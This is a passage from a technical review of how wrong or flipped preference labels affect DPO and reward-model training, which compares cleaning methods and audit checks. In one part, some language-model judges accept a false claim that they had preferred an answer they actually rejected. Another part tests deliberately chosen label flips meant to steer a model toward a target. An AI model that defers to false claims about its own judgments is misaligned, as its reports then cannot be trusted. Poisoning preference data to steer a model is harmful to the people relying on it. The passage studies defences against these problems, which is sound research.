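| None | 72.6 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| 20% | 67.8 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 74.2 |
| 40% | 62.8 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 57.7 | 68.2 |

All three older methods helped when 20 percent of labels were flipped, but none helped at 40 percent. But the 62.8 for ordinary training is doubtful, because one of the five results behind it matches, in every subcategory, a result the paper reports for a different dataset with no flips, probably through a copying error. Correcting it could easily change how cDPO and rDPO compare with ordinary training, but ROPO's five-point deficit would disappear only if the true result were about 25 points lower.

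CRM had the highest average at every flip rate, but it had most of that lead even with no labels flipped. It led ordinary training by 4.3 points with no flips and by 5.4 points with 40 percent of labels flipped.

Filtering explains only part of the improvement. For models trained on Anthropic's data with 40 percent of the labels flipped, ordinary training gave 64.4 percent accuracy on RewardBench and CRM gave 74.4 percent. A single model trained on the sorted pairs without filtering reached 71.5 percent, so the order of the pairs accounts for about seven of the ten points. A single model that filtered its own data reached 67.6 percent, which supports the worry about circularity.

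When 40 percent of the labels were flipped, 83 percent of the labels in the 40 percent of pairs with the highest loss under CRM were flipped ones. An ordinary reward model's loss did nearly as well, at 78 percent. Out of 1,000 pairs, discarding CRM's 400 suspects would remove 332 flipped labels and 68 correct ones. About 11 percent of the remaining labels would still be flipped, down from 40 percent.

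Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, introduced ROPO, which several later papers use as a baseline. It filters out or down-weights pairs with a high loss, and it also changes the loss function. If $m$ is the margin of the answer recorded as chosen, the push on that margin is

$$\frac{4a}{(1+a)^2}\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[1 + a\,\sigma(m)\big]$$

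where $a$ is a constant. If $a$ is 10, a label pushes hardest when the model is almost undecided, and a label that the model finds nearly impossible pushes only a third as hard. In plain DPO, the nearly impossible label would push hardest. ROPO can discard a pair but never reverses its label.

PerpCorrect, which Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, reverses labels that look wrong. It uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Developers first tune a separate model on a small set of pairs with trusted labels, so that it gives better answers lower perplexity. They then compare the perplexities of the two answers in each remaining pair. They reverse the labels that look wrong among the clearest cases, tune the model again on those cases, and use it to correct the rest of the dataset. Unlike CRM and ROPO, PerpCorrect starts from trusted labels outside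 the noisy data.

### A separate weight for every pair

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, from October 2026, introduces a method called RW-DPO that gives each pair a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If the model thinks the recorded label is right with probability $p$, the method takes the chance of seeing that label to be

$$wp + (1-w)(1-p)$$

A weight of 1 means full trust in the label, as in DPO. A weight of one half makes the label uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses it. If each pair's weight could vary freely, the method could treat any label as wrong, so it adds a penalty on weights below 1 that keeps most weights at exactly 1.

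The method starts with an ordinary DPO run. It then calculates every pair's margin and divides it by a measure of how spread out the margins are. A label keeps its full weight if this scaled margin agrees with it or contradicts it only mildly, and gets less weight if the contradiction is stronger. DPO training continues with the new weights, and the method keeps updating them as the model changes.

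The researchers tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback with up to 30 percent random flips. A reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so 50 percent means equally good. cDPO and rDPO received the true flip rate, and PLC-DPO is Cho and colleagues' method for sorting pairs into clean, flipped and tied:

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
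|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO mostly failed to find the flipped labels. RW-DPO lowered the weights of only 30 to 31 percent of the flipped pairs, along with 11 to 13 percent of the others. At best, half of the pairs it down-weighted were flipped. PLC-DPO did no better than chance. With 20 percent of labels flipped, 20 percent of its total correction fell on flipped pairs. Even so, the two methods had almost the same win rates.

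Something else about these methods must therefore improve the win rate. Both beat DPO even with no added flips, which could mean that they handle UltraFeedback's natural errors better or improve training in some way unrelated to wrong labels. Simply softening every label can't be the explanation, because cDPO does that and had the lowest scores. Both methods also slightly lowered pairwise accuracy on clean pairs, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have reached a different conclusion.

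The same paper proves that some wrong labels are impossible to identify from one annotation per pair. Suppose a pair's label is equally likely to be intact or flipped. Even a method that knew the pair's true margin $d$ exactly would misclassify the label with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. That is 10 percent if 90 percent of annotators agree on the pair, and 40 percent if only 60 percent agree. A surprising label on a close pair may record a minority opinion rather than an error. To classify every label correctly in a dataset of 20,000 pairs, a method would need every margin to be about 10 or more, with at least 99.995 percent of annotators agreeing on each pair.

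Wrong labels are much easier to find on clear-cut pairs. In simulations that flipped labels only on pairs with at least 97 percent agreement, RW-DPO flagged 95 percent of the flipped labels and 0.8 percent of the correct ones. PLC-DPO flagged 99 percent of the flipped labels, but also 15 percent of the correct ones. The simulated preferences followed the linear model that the method assumes, but a real language model does not follow it.

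### Clues from the pair and from the annotator

Wrong labels may also have something in common besides a high loss. *When Human Preferences Flip* describes a method called FA-DPO, which learns what kinds of pairs tend to have flipped labels. For each pair, it takes the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities and DPO rewards, and computes the average and the absolute difference of each. These six numbers don't depend on which answer the label favors. A small logistic regression turns them into a flip probability $\varepsilon$ for the pair, and the loss is

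$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big]$$

This is the exact loss for flipped labels from the previous section, but with a separate rate for each pair. Its push on the margin is

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon}$$

When the flip probability $\varepsilon$ is above one half, training favors the answer labeled as rejected. Training alternates between the language model and the logistic regression. If the language model disagrees with the labels especially often on long answers, for example, the regression learns to assign a higher flip probability to pairs with long answers.

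The researchers tested FA-DPO on flips that depend on the features of a pair. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback:

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 62.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 58.9 | 69.8 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 55.2 | 71.0 |
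| 40% | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 54.1 | 70.8 |

FA-DPO lost almost no accuracy, while every other method's accuracy ended close to chance. FA-DPO also performed well in larger models. With 40 percent of labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against the model before preference tuning was 68.5 percent with FA-DPO and 56.1 percent with DPO.

However, these flips were unusually easy to learn. A logistic model scored each pair using the same kinds of features, and the researchers flipped every pair that scored above a threshold. Real mistakes seldom follow such a tidy rule. The researchers made the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features when it estimated the flips. FA-DPO's accuracy was higher with 40 percent flips than with 10 percent, probably because more flips made the rule easier to detect.

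Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, look for evidence in who supplied the label. RE-PO gives each annotator a reliability $\eta$, starting at 0.9. For each label, it then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the label is right:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose the model gives a label a 20 percent chance of being right. Then $w$ is 0.69 if the annotator's reliability is 90 percent and 0.27 if it is 60 percent. The loss gives weight $w$ to the recorded label and $1-w$ to its reverse. After each batch, the method moves each annotator's reliability towards the average $w$ of that annotator's labels.

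RE-PO's push on the margin is $w - p$, which stays positive as long as the annotator's reliability $\eta$ is above one half. This is the same push as FA-DPO's, with $1-\eta$ in place of $\varepsilon$. RE-PO therefore shrinks the influence of a suspect label without reversing it, unless it estimates that the annotator is wrong more often than right. Cao and colleagues, however, describe training on a suspect label as pushing the model towards the opposite preference.

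When Cao and colleagues added known amounts of noise to copies of UltraFeedback, RE-PO's reliability estimates closely followed the true values. In a test with two simulated annotators, RE-PO identified which one was getting worse. On MultiPref, which has labels from 227 people, Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 41.1 percent with RE-PO, compared with 36.7 percent with ordinary DPO.

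The paper's largest gain over DPO, from 28.5 to 35.5 percent for Mistral-7B, is less well supported. The researchers treated that whole dataset as the work of one annotator, so the method couldn't compare annotators. The result also came from the best of the settings they tried. With other starting reliabilities or update speeds, RE-PO scored between 30.1 and 33.4 percent, which still beat DPO, but usually by about two or three points instead of seven.

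### Trimming by possible damage

Yang and colleagues' Trim-K, the trimming method from the previous section, deletes the pairs whose reversal would do the most damage and doesn't try to find wrong labels. To test it, they flipped 30 percent of the labels in 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and trained log-linear models on the result. They used KL divergence to measure how far each model's choices among 100 candidate answers moved from those of a model trained on the original labels. When they flipped the pairs with the greatest possible impact, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO and 0.018 for Trim-K. This test is close to the ideal case for Trim-K, because the flipped pairs are the ones it deletes.

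A second attack chose labels to steer the model towards a particular target. The researchers tested a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with and without trimming. The divergence was 0.130 with the penalty alone and 0.118 with both. Trimming is much less useful when an attacker chooses pairs for other reasons. When an attack is small, the information lost by deleting so many good pairs can outweigh the protection.

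### Does any of this protect harmlessness?

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They combined CRM with DPO to train language models on Anthropic's data, and GPT-4 compared the answers with reference answers. The table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses for DPO and for the first of CRM's two models (the second was similar):

| Labels flipped | Training | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss |
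|---|---|---|---|
| None | DPO | 80 / 12 / 8 | 65 / 12 / 23 |
| None | CRM | 84 / 8 / 8 | 73 / 11 / 16 |
| 20% | DPO | 77 / 13 / 10 | 63 / 13 / 24 |
| 20% | CRM | 82 / 11 / 7 | 73 / 10 / 17 |
| 40% | DPO | 70 / 17 / 13 | 61 / 30 / 9 |
| 40% | CRM | 80 / 9 / 11 | 71 / 12 / 17 |

If a tie counts as half a win, CRM's harmlessness lead over DPO was 7.5 points on the original labels, 8.5 points with 20 percent of labels flipped, and only 1 point with 40 percent flipped. Between the original labels and 40 percent flips, DPO's score rose from 71 to 76, while CRM's fell from 78.5 to 77. Counting only wins makes CRM seem to protect harmlessness, because it leads by 10 points at 40 percent flips, but this leaves out DPO's losses, which fell from 23 to 9 percent at that flip rate. CRM's helpfulness lead grew from 2 points to 6.

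The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench's safety section doesn't show consistent protection either:

| Training data | Labels flipped | Ordinary | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 80.3 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 80.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 71.2 | 76.2 | 61.6 | 52.2 | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 76.5 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 61.1 | 57.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | Unclear | 74.8 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 60.4 |
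| Skywork-Reward | 20% | 82.6 | 90.4 | 89.1 | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| Skywork-Reward | 40% | 58.8 | 59.6 | 63.1 | 42.1 | 59.9 |

(The unclear entry is the apparent copying error.) CRM was clearly safer than ordinary training in only one of the five rows where the two can be compared. Its high overall accuracy came mainly from the reasoning section. For the model trained on HH-RLHF, the reasoning score even rose from 82.3 to 86.2 percent as the flip rate increased from zero to 40 percent, so that score probably reflects something besides label quality. CRM did better on the harmlessness part of another benchmark, RMB, scoring 64.0 percent with 40 percent flips, compared with 60.5 percent for ordinary training.

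Filtering out natural errors may help more. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the half of Anthropic's pairs with the lowest loss, the resulting language model won 64.3 percent of its harmlessness comparisons, compared with 40.3 percent when they used the full dataset. The share of comparisons it lost fell by only three points, however, so most of the gain came from ties becoming wins.

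Two other papers from 2026 focus on safety. *CompassDPO* uses the DPO margin during training to limit how much unreliable pairs distort each batch's update. It needs no separate reward model, but its evidence therefore comes from the model being trained. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* tests a method called ShaPO with up to 40 percent of labels flipped. Robust methods that reweight or filter the data slowed the decline in win rate, but their win rates still fell a lot under heavy noise. A version of ShaPO that gets its signal from an external reward model had the highest win rate at every flip rate, as expected, since flipping the training labels doesn't affect that model.

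### An independent comparison of cleaning methods

The results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 existing ways to clean a dataset. It doesn't include the newer methods above, but it does test some of the same kinds of evidence. Yeh and Li added no flips. They cleaned four public datasets, used each one to tune Llama3-8B with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and had a separate reward model score the answers. The table gives the average score for some of the methods:

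| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward models trained on the same data, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward models trained on the same data, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
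| Perplexity-based difficulty, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Perplexity-based difficulty, reverse | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |
| Majority of six outside reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six outside reward models, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep only complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Yeh and Li got the best score on all four datasets by removing the pairs whose labels contradicted most of the outside reward models. This also raised scores on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, the two harmlessness datasets, for all five base models they tried. Filtering with reward models trained on the suspect data itself helped much less, even though Yeh and Li reported the best of four removal rates for that method.

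Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than reversing their labels. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked as unreliable. Many had vague or incomplete prompts, and both answers were generic or made up. Reversing the label on such a pair only replaces one poor example with another. In Anthropic's data, GPT-4o and the majority vote often disagreed when both answers were harmful. GPT-4o had to choose one, so about half of these pairs stayed in the dataset.

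The benchmark can't measure how many wrong labels each method caught, because nobody knows the true labels. Keeping only complex prompts (the last row of the table) involves no label checking, yet it beat most of the label-checking methods on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. A higher score after cleaning might therefore mean only that the remaining prompts are better.

Individual scores can also be erratic. Removing pairs only when all six outside reward models rejected the label gave 3.27 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 8.48 for removal by majority vote and 6.32 for no cleaning. It's hard to see why removing the most suspicious pairs would lower the score so much. The scores are a reward model's ratings of general quality, so even the best result doesn't prove that a model would refuse dangerous requests more often.

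Yeh and Li also tested rDPO on the four uncleaned datasets, and it scored lower than DPO on all of them. Removing pairs by majority vote improved rDPO's score every time, so cleaning still helps with a robust loss like rDPO.

### Why a correct label can look wrong

Most of these methods treat a label as suspect when it conflicts with the prediction of the model being trained. Like Dr. DPO, they can therefore treat a correct label as an error when that prediction is wrong.

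Suppose a model usually complies with a rare kind of dangerous request, and gives a label favoring refusal only a 1 percent chance of being right. DPO would push the model towards refusal with a force of 0.99, while RE-PO, with an annotator reliability of 90 percent, would push with a force of only 0.07. RE-PO would treat a flipped label the same way if the model gave it the same probability. CRM might drop the refusal label. If pairs about harmful requests make up 5 percent of the dataset and have the highest losses, dropping 20 percent of each batch could remove all of them.

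The safety scores for UltraFeedback fit this explanation. UltraFeedback is a general dataset, so correct labels on safety pairs may look unusual. ROPO and CRM, which discard pairs with a high loss, had the two lowest safety scores at both flip rates. cDPO and rDPO, which keep every pair, scored 13 to 19 points higher with 20 percent of labels flipped. With no labels flipped, CRM also scored 12 points below ordinary training. This pattern doesn't appear in the other two datasets, and the experiment didn't track which pairs the methods discarded, so the evidence is only suggestive.

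A consistent block of wrong labels creates the opposite problem. In the faulty import from earlier, only 42 percent of the labels on harmful requests favor the safe answer, so the model learns to prefer the harmful one. The correct labels then have the higher loss, so a filter that removes high-loss labels will remove more correct labels than reversed ones and strengthen the model's preference for the harmful answer.

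Such methods can do little about consistent errors, as the simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* show. When the label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, RW-DPO lowered the error in the learned direction only from 0.59 to 0.57, while a fit to the true labels had an error of 0.15. RW-DPO uses an initial DPO fit to identify unreliable labels, and according to the paper, flips of this kind can make that fit point the wrong way.

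FA-DPO did well even though its flips were also concentrated on certain pairs, probably because the preference for better answers is much the same at any length, so the model could learn it from the unflipped pairs and use it to detect the flipped ones. Refusing dangerous requests is harder to learn from other topics. If nearly all the pairs that teach it are in the faulty file, little in the rest of the data will contradict them. FA-DPO's results also depended on when the flip estimator was trained. With 20 percent of labels flipped in one of Anthropic's datasets, training it before the main alternation raised the win rate from 57 to 70 percent in one setting and from 53 to 83 percent in another.

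Information from outside the labels can help find the wrong ones. Developers who record which file each label came from could treat each file as an annotator in RE-PO, although one bad topic in an otherwise good file would barely change that file's average. Outside reward models, which never trained on the faulty file, would probably reject most of the reversed labels. But they might also reject correct labels that follow an unusual rule, such as a company's decision to refuse a kind of request that most other models answer.

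## Which measurements reveal that some labels are wrong?

Teams routinely track training loss, accuracy, reward margins and a few tests of the finished model. Most of these measurements change very little when only a small share of the labels is reversed, and some can even look better when the wrong labels follow a pattern. A developer whose import script reversed labels by mistake may therefore have no reason to suspect it. The checks that work best use information from outside the suspect labels.

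### Would the annotators notice?

Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* looks at several points where someone might catch a reversed label, starting with the annotator. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. After each of ten of these choices, a new page showed one of the two answers and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. The page showed the answer they had chosen six times and the answer they had rejected four times.

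The participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. In 42 cases, the participant's explanation fitted the swapped answer. In another 69, it fitted the answer they had originally picked, so they may have been writing from memory without reading the page closely.

Many annotation platforms show the two answers side by side, but this page never did, so the swaps may have been harder to spot. The experiment also doesn't measure how often labels get swapped in practice. But it suggests that asking annotators to explain their choices is a weak safeguard, and such explanations can't reveal that a script reversed the labels afterwards.

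Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models acting as judges, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent of cases. Some of the nine probably noticed the error only by rereading their own reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent when it had initially given its choice without reasons.

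### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Wu then trained reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, with 0 to 50 percent of the labels swapped at random. One model, DeBERTa, had 86 million parameters, and the other, Gemma-2, had 2 billion. This table gives the results for the smaller model on 8,552 test pairs:

| Labels swapped | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Comparisons with a clean model that detected the swaps |
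|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

Few teams would investigate a drop of 0.9 points in accuracy. The paper describes accuracy as virtually unchanged under corruption, which is fair only at the lowest corruption rate. The model started about 17 points above guessing and lost 4.5 of them, about a quarter, at 30 percent corruption. Natural errors in the test labels also hide part of the damage. If a quarter of those labels are wrong, a true fall of 1.8 points is measured as 0.9.

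The average reward margin fell faster. According to fitted curves, it halved when about 16 percent of labels were swapped in the small model and 33 percent in the larger one. The formula for random flips gives 19 to 25 percent for pairs on which up to 90 percent of annotators agree, so both models are somewhat outside the expected range. The 33 percent figure is rough because there were no tests between 30 and 50 percent.

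Some rankings also changed, which smaller margins alone would not cause. With 10 percent of the labels swapped, the small model ranked 11 percent of the test pairs differently from the clean model. It also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30 percent swapped.

The last column of the table comes from McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same pairs and ignores the pairs where both are right or both are wrong. With 10 percent swaps, the clean and corrupted models disagreed on about 970 pairs, and the clean model was right on about 77 more of them. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 31. A second test, which used five trained models for each condition, detected the swaps at every rate.

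Finding evidence of the corruption took either several training runs or a reference model known to be clean, and few teams have either. A model trained on an earlier, trusted batch of labels might serve as the reference if both batches cover similar prompts.

### Swaps on close pairs, and answers picked by a corrupted model

Wu also swapped 30 percent of the labels, chosen by the gap between the two answers' scores. Swapping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly eliminated the margin in both models, while swapping those with the largest gaps left it largely intact. In the small model, the small-gap swaps changed the ranking of 40 percent of the test pairs, almost as many as randomly swapping 50 percent of the labels did. The large-gap swaps changed 23 percent.

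This pattern is hard to explain. The paper suggests that a reward model learns most from close pairs. That is true when the labels are correct, but a clear pair with a reversed label gets the most weight, so swapping the clearest pairs should do the most harm. Gao and colleagues also found that errors on close pairs did no more damage than random errors. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because both models showed it, but it needs repeating on other data, and the paper doesn't state which model's margins were used to sort the pairs.

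In the last experiment, a language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from groups of 1 to 64. The clean reward model then scored the picks. The clean model's own picks from groups of 64 scored 0.335 higher than a random answer. This gain shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared when half the labels were swapped.

Yet every reward model's score for its own picks kept rising as the groups grew, even when 50 percent of the labels were swapped. This was bound to happen because the highest of 64 scores is higher on average than the highest of 32, whatever the scores measure. A team that watched only this score would see it rise steadily even if the reward model had learned nothing useful.

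The judge in this experiment was a small reward model trained on the same dataset, so the results don't show how people would have rated the picks. Another clean model trained with a different random seed would also disagree with the judge sometimes, so part of the loss at low swap rates may not reflect worse answers.

Wrong labels may affect larger reward models less, but standard benchmarks can fail to reveal the corruption in them too. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced 25 percent of the labels for their 8-billion-parameter model, which reversed about 11 percent of all the labels. The model's average score fell from 84.3 to 80.4 percent on RewardBench but stayed at about 65 percent on RM-Bench.

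### Training loss

Flipped labels raise the lowest loss a model can reach without memorizing. If 90 percent of annotators agree on each pair, that minimum is 0.33, and flipping 10 percent of the labels raises it to 0.47. But a clean dataset on which only 82 percent of annotators agree on each pair would also give 0.47, so the loss alone isn't enough to tell wrong labels from difficult pairs.

The loss can also rise when the labels are only slightly wrong. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted graded labels by one level, their model fitted the training data less well, but its performance on clean held-out labels hardly changed. Replacing labels at random worsened both the fit and the held-out performance.

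Memorization makes the loss even harder to interpret. *Planning to Learn* (2026) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with 30 percent of the labels flipped. With the usual loss, the probability the network gave the flipped labels dipped early, then rose for the rest of training as the network memorized them. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, networks learned wrong labels before clean ones on handwritten digits, as they had in arithmetic. In either case, the training loss can keep falling while the model learns wrong labels.

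### Training accuracy and margins

High training accuracy is also poor evidence that the labels are good. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi et al., 2026) rebuilt an existing DPO dataset by delta learning, with a larger model writing every chosen answer and a smaller model writing every rejected one. Training accuracy was about 27 percent higher than with the original data, and margins were larger. But the original data raised OLMo2-1B's average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the rebuilt versions left it almost unchanged.

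The models seem to have learned to recognize who wrote each answer. For one pair of writers, a simple classifier given only formatting, such as bold text, could perfectly separate the chosen answers to mathematics problems from the rejected ones. Mixing answers from nine models, still without a judge, partly restored the gains for three of the four models tested. *Icon²* (2025) also treats training accuracy that rises quickly towards 100 percent as a warning sign of such shortcuts. Wrong labels that consistently favor a style or length could raise training accuracy in the same way.

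Even correct labels and near-perfect accuracy don't guarantee that a model's behavior will change. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes an attempt to teach a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In each pair, the chosen answer was a refusal and the rejected one was the model's own harmful reply. DPO reached an accuracy of about 100 percent and a margin of 1.03, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Accuracy and margin compare the probabilities of two finished answers. They don't show how the model will begin its own answer, and this model still began by complying.

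A large margin can also hide damage, because the margin can grow while the chosen answer becomes less likely. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for models that use software tools. The best guide to which checkpoint to keep was whether the chosen answers had become more likely than before training. The chosen answers had become more likely in the Brazilian model too, so that check can't replace a test of behavior either.

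Accuracy on clean held-out pairs is better evidence, but it can still mislead about the quality of the answers a model writes. *When Human Preferences Flip* reports this accuracy for Pythia-1B trained with DPO, along with the model's win rate against its version before DPO. On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data, feature-dependent flipping of 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy from 98.9 to 93.5 percent and the win rate from 87 to 34 percent. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40 percent lowered accuracy almost to chance, but the win rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent.

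An idealized calculation shows how little the overall figures would reveal about the faulty import, which reversed 3,000 of the 5,000 labels on harmful requests in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. It assumes that 90 percent of annotators prefer the better answer in every pair and that the model learns the resulting margins exactly. The last column shows what would happen if the script had reversed all 5,000. Accuracy and margins are for held-out pairs with the same flaws as the training data:

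| Measurement | No flips | 10% random flips | 3,000 harmful-request labels reversed | All 5,000 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss without memorizing | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 90% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Average margin, all pairs | 1.76 | 0.97 | 1.67 | 1.76 |
| Average margin, harmful requests | 1.76 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.76 |
| Harmful-request labels that favor the safe answer | 90% | 82% | 42% | 10% |

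The faulty import teaches the model to prefer harmful answers but barely changes the overall loss, accuracy and margin. The margin on harmful requests alone falls almost to zero, so breaking the margins down by topic would reveal the problem without any new labels.

But that check fails if the script reverses every label in the topic. The labels are still as consistent as before, and the model learns the wrong preference with full confidence. Only the last row of the table then reveals the problem, and only to someone who knows that the safe answer should usually win.

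### Tests of the finished model

Scores on capability benchmarks can stay the same when preference labels are wrong, so a team has to test the behavior it cares about. Testing how the model responds to harmful requests can reveal a loss of safety even if the labels were perfectly consistent. But the test doesn't reveal the cause, and the team gets the result only after training.

These tests are often too small. If a model refuses none of 16 harmful requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. Menezes and colleagues point out that a test with 16 requests can't reliably distinguish a refusal rate of 93.8 percent from one of 75 percent. They tested the final version of their model, which was trained on example refusals instead of DPO pairs, on 218 harmful requests. It refused 97.2 percent of them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 94.1 to 98.7. They also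 tested it on 184 harmless requests to check that it hadn't learned to refuse everything.

The scoring needs checking too. An automatic check counted six of the 218 answers as failures to refuse, but the researchers read the six and found only one that was harmful. In a separate test, the AI judge refused to score answers to two of the six safety prompts, whatever the answers were, so the average covered only four prompts. Eight of the project's earlier result files had the same gap. Missing scores are especially risky when the unscored prompts are the ones where wrong labels harmed the model's answers.

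### How many labels to recheck

A more direct check is to have a careful second judge relabel a sample of pairs, called a clean audit set, without seeing the recorded labels. Suppose this judge would reject 25 percent of the labels in an untouched dataset, which is a realistic figure. Cho and colleagues, who developed PLC-DPO, scored 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs with an independent reward model, and the scores contradicted 22.9 percent of the labels.

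Flipping 10 percent of the labels at random then raises the rejection rate to 30 percent. If $d_0$ is the natural disagreement and $d_1$ is the rate after the flips, the number of pairs the judge must relabel to tell them apart is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{d_0(1-d_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{d_1(1-d_1)}}{d_1-d_0}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, which means a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nobody has flipped any labels. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting flips if there are any.

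| What happened | Where the judge samples | Rejection rate | Pairs to relabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% random flips | Whole dataset | 30% | About 610 |
| Faulty import, 3% flipped overall | Whole dataset | 26.5% | About 6,600 |
| Faulty import, 60% flipped on harmful requests | Harmful requests only | 55% | About 18 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of pairs needed when the sample is this small, and an exact calculation for the last row gives 21. Even so, detecting the same 3,000 wrong labels takes about 1/300 as many pairs if the judge samples from the right topic.

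The team doesn't need to know in advance which topic has faulty labels, because it can test each topic separately. If there are 20 topics, each test needs a stricter threshold of 0.25 percent to keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5 percent, which raises the sample to about 33 pairs per topic. That makes 660 pairs in total, a tenth of what one overall test would need.

The team can reach different conclusions from the same labels depending on how it counts them. A random sample of 610 pairs would include about 30 on harmful requests. A test of the overall rejection rate would detect the faulty import only about one time in seven. A separate test of those 30 pairs would detect it about three times in four, even at the stricter threshold. But if harmful requests made up only 1 percent of the data, the sample would include about six, too few for the separate test, and the team would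 have to sample that topic deliberately.

A larger overall sample also doesn't remove the uncertainty about the rate of natural disagreement, which the formula treats as known exactly. The faulty import raises the overall rejection rate by only 1.5 points, less than the 2.1-point gap between the assumed 25 percent and the 22.9 percent that Cho and colleagues measured. An outside reward model could check every pair cheaply, but the team still wouldn't know whether a rate of 26.5 percent was normal for that judge. The 30-point rise on harmful requests is much harder to mistake for an ordinary difference between judges, so how a team divides its audit by topic matters more than how many pairs it relabels.

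A judge's normal rejection rate can also vary by topic. If the judge would normally reject 40 percent of the labels on an especially difficult topic, flipping 60 percent of that topic's labels raises the rate only to 52 percent, and detecting that increase takes about 130 pairs. Ideally, the team would measure each topic's normal rejection rate on an earlier batch it trusts.

### Choosing what to sample

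Research on other kinds of data suggests dividing up an audit by how much each error matters. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. Wrong species names had inflated a biodiversity score from 4.94 to 8.16, and some errors mattered far more than others. For example, recording cattle as a lion could add a rare species that wasn't there.

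Their method, ATLAS, splits the records into groups and estimates how uncertain each group's labels are. It then samples each group mainly in proportion to its number of unchecked records multiplied by that uncertainty. To estimate the overall error rate to within 2 points, ATLAS typically needed 603 expert checks, while a standard formula for random samples required 4,154. Auditors can also look at the results after every check and stop once the estimate is precise enough. Repeated looks with the ordinary test above would push the false alarm rate over the stated 5 percent.

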